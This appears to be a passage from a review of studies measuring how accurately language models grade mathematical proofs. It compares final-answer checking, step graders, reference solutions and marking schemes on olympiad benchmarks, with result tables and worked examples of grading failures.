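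Sheng, Lyu and colleagues tested final-answer grading and whole-solution grading on the same material in *Solving Inequality Proofs with Large Language Models* (June 2025). They turned inequality proofs into questions with short answers, such as finding the largest C for which a + b ≥ C√(ab) holds for all positive a and b. A solver can try a = b = 1, see that C is at most 2, and correctly guess 2 without proving the inequality for other values of a and b.

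GPT-4o mini, a smaller and cheaper version of GPT-4o, graded final answers with 100% accuracy on 80 human-labelled solutions. The lower bound of the Wilson interval is 95%. When a single general-purpose model graded whole solutions, including the steps, its grades agreed poorly with the human labels, also on 80 examples.

Sheng and colleagues improved grading by splitting the task among four step graders, each with a separate prompt to look for one common flaw. Accuracy was 91% for conclusions drawn from a few examples, 96% for logical gaps, 96% for careless use of approximations and 71% for arithmetic errors. If the graders' mistakes were independent, all four verdicts would be right on about 60% of solutions. The combined verdict would be right more often, since one correctly detected flaw is enough to fail a solution.

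Checking the steps changed the ranking of solvers as well as their scores. GPT-4o fell from 37.5% on final answers to 3.0% when its solutions also had to pass the four step graders, and o1 fell from 62.5% to 8.0%. Grok 3 mini had the best final-answer score, 71.5%, but scored only 6.0% when the steps counted. o3 scored 37.0% on final answers, under a limit of 10,000 tokens, but came first with 21.0% when the steps counted. The graders' errors affect these figures, but they alone are unlikely to explain such a large gap between Grok 3 mini and o3.

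### Graders that give too many points

Contest markers also have to award partial credit, and the first automatic graders of olympiad proofs were far too generous. Petrov and colleagues collected 264 solutions to the six USAMO problems of 2025, four from each of 11 solvers on every problem. Two experts graded each solution from 0 to 7, and then three models graded the same solutions. Each model was given a marking scheme, a correct solution, an example of a graded solution and an instruction to check that every step was present and rigorous.

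The three graders were o4-mini, o3-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in reasoning mode, so none is GPT-4-class. The table shows average totals out of 42 for some of the solvers.

| Solver | Human experts | o3-mini | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (May 2025) | 12.6 | 18.4 | 15.2 | 12.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10.3 | 19.6 | 19.3 | 13.8 |
| o4-mini | 8.0 | 21.3 | 23.3 | 15.9 |
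| QwQ-32B | 1.2 | 23.8 | 18.8 | 7.1 |
| o1-pro | 1.2 | 19.3 | 21.0 | 12.8 |
| o3-mini | 0.9 | 19.5 | 17.1 | 11.1 |
| Average of all 11 | 4.6 | 18.7 | 17.5 | 9.4 |

o3-mini and Claude gave about four times as many points as the experts. Subtracting a constant would not have repaired their grades, because they also ranked the solvers badly. o3-mini put QwQ-32B first, though the experts gave it almost nothing, and put the experts' favourite ninth. Across the 11 solvers, the correlation with the experts' totals was about 0.2 for o3-mini, 0.3 for Claude and 0.65 for o4-mini.

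o4-mini was the best of the three but favoured solutions from its own company. It added an average of 8.5 points to the experts' totals for the four OpenAI solvers and 2.8 points for the other seven. The paper puts the bias at 41.3%, but its appendix defines this number as the 95th percentile of the differences that chance alone would produce, so the raw gap is easier to interpret. The experts found that OpenAI's models wrote the clearest solutions, and o4-mini may have been rewarding clear writing.

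GPT-4o was not among the graders in this experiment. It probably would not have done better than o4-mini, since it was much worse at finding errors than even the older o1-mini.

By October 2025, a stronger model could tell complete proofs from incomplete ones but still gave too much partial credit. *REFGRADER* (Mahdavi, Mahdavinia and colleagues, 2025) used Gemini 2.5 Pro to grade two sets of solutions. One contains 385 solutions to problems from the 2025 IMO and USAMO, with human grades from MathArena. The other contains Gemini's own solutions to 90 problems from the 2017 to 2023 IMO shortlists, with human grades on a four-point scale.

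When Gemini saw only the problem and the solution, its grades on the MathArena set had a correlation of 0.67 with the human grades but were off by 2.32 points on average. Giving every solution the average human grade would have produced an average error of only 1.87 points. On the shortlist set, the corresponding errors were 1.76 and 1.68. Gemini did well on solutions that deserved at least 5 points, but it gave a few points too many to those that deserved 0 to 3, and it almost never gave a grade below 3.

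The effect of Gemini's grading errors depends on how a benchmark uses the grades. If only complete proofs count, its errors at the bottom of the scale do little harm, and Mahdavi and colleagues expect it to perform well when its grades are reduced to correct or incorrect. The errors matter more when a benchmark averages scores on the 0–7 scale. Most attempts by weak solvers deserve 0 points, so a grader that routinely gives them 3 makes the solvers look much better than they are.

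### How a reference solution helps

A missing step is hard to notice if the grader doesn't know that the proof needs it. A reference solution supplies that information, and a marking scheme adds what each step is worth. One of the USAMO problems in Petrov and colleagues' test fixes two positive integers k and d. The solver must prove that, for every sufficiently large odd n, all the digits of nᵏ in base 2n are greater than d. The marking scheme awards the seven points as follows:

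- one for a formula for each digit;
- three for rewriting the formula in a form that is easy to bound;
- two for the bound itself;
- one for choosing a large enough n and showing that nᵏ has at most k digits.

The fact about the number of digits takes one line to prove, since nᵏ is smaller than (2n)ᵏ. A grader without the scheme might well consider it too obvious to mention and award full marks to a solution that omits it, but the scheme deducts exactly one point for the omission.

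Mahdavi and colleagues measured how much each kind of help contributes. They collected correct solutions from the AoPS forum. Gemini then grouped these by approach and picked the group closest to the solution under review. In the fuller versions, Gemini also divided the chosen reference into its main ideas and used them to write a seven-point marking scheme before grading. The table gives quadratic weighted kappa (QWK) and the average error in points.

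| What Gemini had besides the problem and the solution | QWK, MathArena | QWK, shortlist | Error, MathArena | Error, shortlist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.36 | 0.43 | 2.32 | 1.76 |
| A similar reference solution | 0.42 | 0.55 | 2.27 | 1.58 |
| The reference and its own marking scheme | 0.67 | 0.70 | 1.49 | 1.26 |
| The reference and a scheme based on intermediate results | 0.73 | 0.71 | 1.26 | 1.20 |

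On the MathArena set, the reference solution alone helped only a little, and most of the improvement came with the marking scheme. That fits the earlier finding about Gemini's grades. The model could already recognise a complete proof but lacked a rule for scoring an incomplete one. Averaging several Gemini grades for each solution brought no consistent gain, so the extra computation doesn't explain the improvement.

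Giving weaker models a reference solution and marking scheme can make their grading worse. Ospanov and colleagues tested models with and without this material. It raised QWK by 0.06 on average, but GPT-5 mini and Qwen3-8B agreed better with human graders without it. These models often failed to follow the reference proof and made up details about it. GPT-4o's skill with reference answers therefore doesn't guarantee that it can use a reference proof.

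### Average scores and single proofs

Luong and colleagues' ProofAutoGrader gives Gemini 2.5 Pro everything a human marker would have: the problem, a reference solution, grading guidelines for that problem and the solution to be graded. They compared its grades with those experts had given to 840 solutions from 14 systems on IMO-ProofBench, which has 30 basic and 30 advanced proof problems. The correlation between the systems' average human and automatic grades was 0.96 on the basic problems and 0.93 on the advanced ones. For 170 internal Google systems, the correlation on the advanced problems was 0.87.

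The 0.93 correlation is weaker evidence than it looks because one system was far ahead of the rest. The experts gave 12 of the 14 systems less than 25%, another 37.6%, and the version of Gemini Deep Think that reached gold-medal standard at the IMO 65.7%. A grader would produce a high correlation just by scoring that last system far above the others. The top three systems were also all based on Gemini, so if ProofAutoGrader gives related models higher marks, as o4-mini seemed to, that bias would raise the correlation in this test. The 0.87 comes from many more systems and is better evidence that the averages are useful.

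Grading one proof at a time gives much weaker results. Luong and colleagues also built IMO-GradingBench, a set of 1,000 solutions to the advanced problems. The grader sees only the problem and the solution, and has to sort the solution into one of four categories, which correspond to human grades of 7, 4 to 6, 1 to 3, and 0. The categories are about equally common, so guessing would be right 25% of the time.

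| Grader | Right category | Average error, in points out of 7 |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 54.0% | 1.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | 52.5% | 1.4 |
| Gemini Deep Think (IMO gold) | 50.2% | 1.3 |
| o4-mini | 47.3% | 1.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 44.3% | 2.1 |

The categories are coarser than the human grades, so even perfect sorting would leave an average error of about 0.3 points. Some of the mistakes are mild, such as grading a 6 as a 7. But an error of 1.3 to 2.1 points on a single proof is large when contestants usually either solve a problem fully or make little progress. Gemini Deep Think wrote proofs that earned about two thirds of the available points, yet it put half of the solutions it graded in the wrong category.

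Gemini 2.5 Pro ranks last here, although it is the model used in ProofAutoGrader. ProofAutoGrader is given reference solutions, and its correlations are computed from averages over 30 problems. Researchers can probably use it to compare systems over dozens of proofs, provided the systems are not close in performance. For individual proofs, Luong and colleagues recommend using it alongside human verification, and they based their own main results on expert grades.

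### A proof the reference did not anticipate

A solver may prove a result differently from the reference solution. ProofAutoGrader's instructions describe the reference as one valid approach, but its guidelines for partial credit still follow the expected approach. One of the failures that Luong and colleagues report in an appendix illustrates this problem.

The problem concerns an acute triangle ABC, where D and E are the feet of the altitudes from B and C. The reflections of E in AC and BC are E₁ and E₂. The circle through C, E₁ and E₂ has centre O and meets AC again at X. The solver must prove that XO is perpendicular to DE.

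The solution under review used an approach found in neither the reference nor the guidelines. It relied on a "key lemma" about three fixed lines through C. Any circle through C meets these lines again at X, P and Q, and according to the lemma, the circle always crosses CX at the same angle. This is false as stated, because a circle can pass through C in any direction.

The lemma is easy to repair by requiring the segment PQ to keep a fixed direction. All the circles are then enlargements of one another from the point C, and enlargements preserve angles. The rest of the solution was complete, and the human grader gave it 6 points out of 7. ProofAutoGrader gave it 0 on the grounds that the whole argument depended on a false lemma.

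ProofAutoGrader had found a real error but misjudged how much it mattered. Its instructions allowed only 7, 6, 1 or 0 points, which left little room for an intermediate score. They reserve the 6 for minor errors and small gaps, and the 1 for substantial progress that the guidelines mention. A solution that has a serious but repairable flaw and follows a route the guidelines don't cover can therefore hardly receive anything but 0.

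Nobody reports how often this happens. Luong and colleagues say that contestants rarely produce a solution completely outside the marking scheme, which usually covers the one or two most common approaches. Models may do so more often. In Petrov and colleagues' test, 9 of the 44 attempts at the geometry problem were correct, and all nine relied on long algebraic calculation with no geometric insight. The human judges could award points for an approach that didn't fit the scheme, and an automatic grader needs to be able to do the same.

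The reference material also doesn't prevent the opposite error. In another appendix case, four positive numbers satisfy 2(x + y + z + t) ≥ xyzt, and the solver must prove that x² + y² + z² + t² ≥ xyzt. The solver correctly noted that x + y + z + t is at least 4 times the fourth root of xyzt, but then "substituted" this into the given condition and concluded that 8 times the fourth root of xyzt is at least xyzt.

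That step treats two lower bounds on the same sum as if one had to be larger than the other. It fails for the numbers 100, 1, 1 and 1, which satisfy the condition, since 206 is more than 100, but 8 times the fourth root of 100 is only about 25. The human grader gave the solution 0 points, while ProofAutoGrader accepted the substitution as valid. A correct proof by another method helped little here, because the grader had to notice that an ordinary-looking line of algebra did not follow.

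### Planted errors and human disagreement

In October 2026, Ospanov and colleagues reported that newer models still agreed with human graders less than two experts agreed with each other. Their test set, Trojan-Bench, consists of the 48 USAMO solutions with inserted errors, on which the two experts had a QWK of 0.76. Given a reference solution and a marking scheme, every model scored below 0.70, a threshold taken from automated scoring in education. Without these, the best model reached 0.53.

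The models also differed greatly. The table shows four of them with the full material. In the first method, each model graded every solution 16 times and its most common grade counted. A positive average error means that the model gave too many points on average.

| Model | QWK, majority vote | Average error | QWK, MABGrader | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.64 | −0.6 | 0.66 | −0.6 |
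| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.45 | +1.4 | 0.63 | +0.3 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.30 | +1.8 | 0.57 | −1.0 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.28 | +2.2 | 0.35 | +0.2 |

In MABGrader, Ospanov and colleagues' own method, the model first writes a defence of every possible grade from 0 to 7. It then repeatedly scores how fair a defence is, concentrating on the grades that look most promising or that it has examined least. This improved Gemini's and Qwen's grading a great deal, mainly by making it less generous. The method works only for problems that have a reference proof and a marking scheme.

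The errors in Trojan-Bench are artificial. Ospanov and colleagues started with a correct solution, chose a target grade at random, and inserted errors that should lower the grade to that target, such as imprecise notation or an unjustified use of a lemma. This gives good control over what the grader has to find, but the altered solutions differ from real solver output in ways that could raise or lower the scores.

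Grading is easier here because each flawed solution still follows the reference, so a grader can compare the two almost line by line and doesn't encounter unconventional proofs. But the text around the flaw is polished and correct, so it shows fewer signs of error than a model's failed attempt, which may rest on a guessed pattern or a theorem that doesn't exist. Random target grades also produce more solutions with middling scores than a contest does. Luong and colleagues note that the great majority of olympiad solutions get 0 to 2 points or 5 to 7. Trojan-Bench therefore mostly tests partial credit, where models are weakest, and its figures shouldn't be read as error rates for ordinary contest grading.

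The sample is also small. If we treat QWK as an ordinary correlation, a value of 0.66 from 48 solutions has a 95% interval of roughly 0.46 to 0.80, which includes the experts' 0.76. The interval for 0.53 is about 0.29 to 0.71, which excludes it. The true uncertainty is probably larger, because the 48 solutions come from only six problems. The evidence that models trail experts is therefore fairly good when they have no reference material, but weak for the best model with a marking scheme.

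Experts grading full solutions are a less reliable standard than the students checking final answers, who initially agreed on 97 of 100. Ospanov and colleagues cite about 90% agreement between people who mark contest proofs simply right or wrong. Their own two experts gave the same grade on the 0–7 scale to 58% of the solutions.

Zheng and colleagues ran into the same difficulty with ProcessBench. Their annotators hesitated so much over olympiad solutions that they were given the reference solutions. Three people checked each solution, and up to two more joined if they disagreed. In the Omni-MATH part of the final set, the first three annotators had all agreed on 80% of the sound solutions but only 48% of the flawed ones.

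Zheng and colleagues discarded solutions on which fewer than three of the five experts agreed, about 30% of the material. GPT-4o's results therefore cover only solutions with a majority verdict. It would probably have done worse on the others, but without an agreed human verdict there was no way to measure its accuracy on them.
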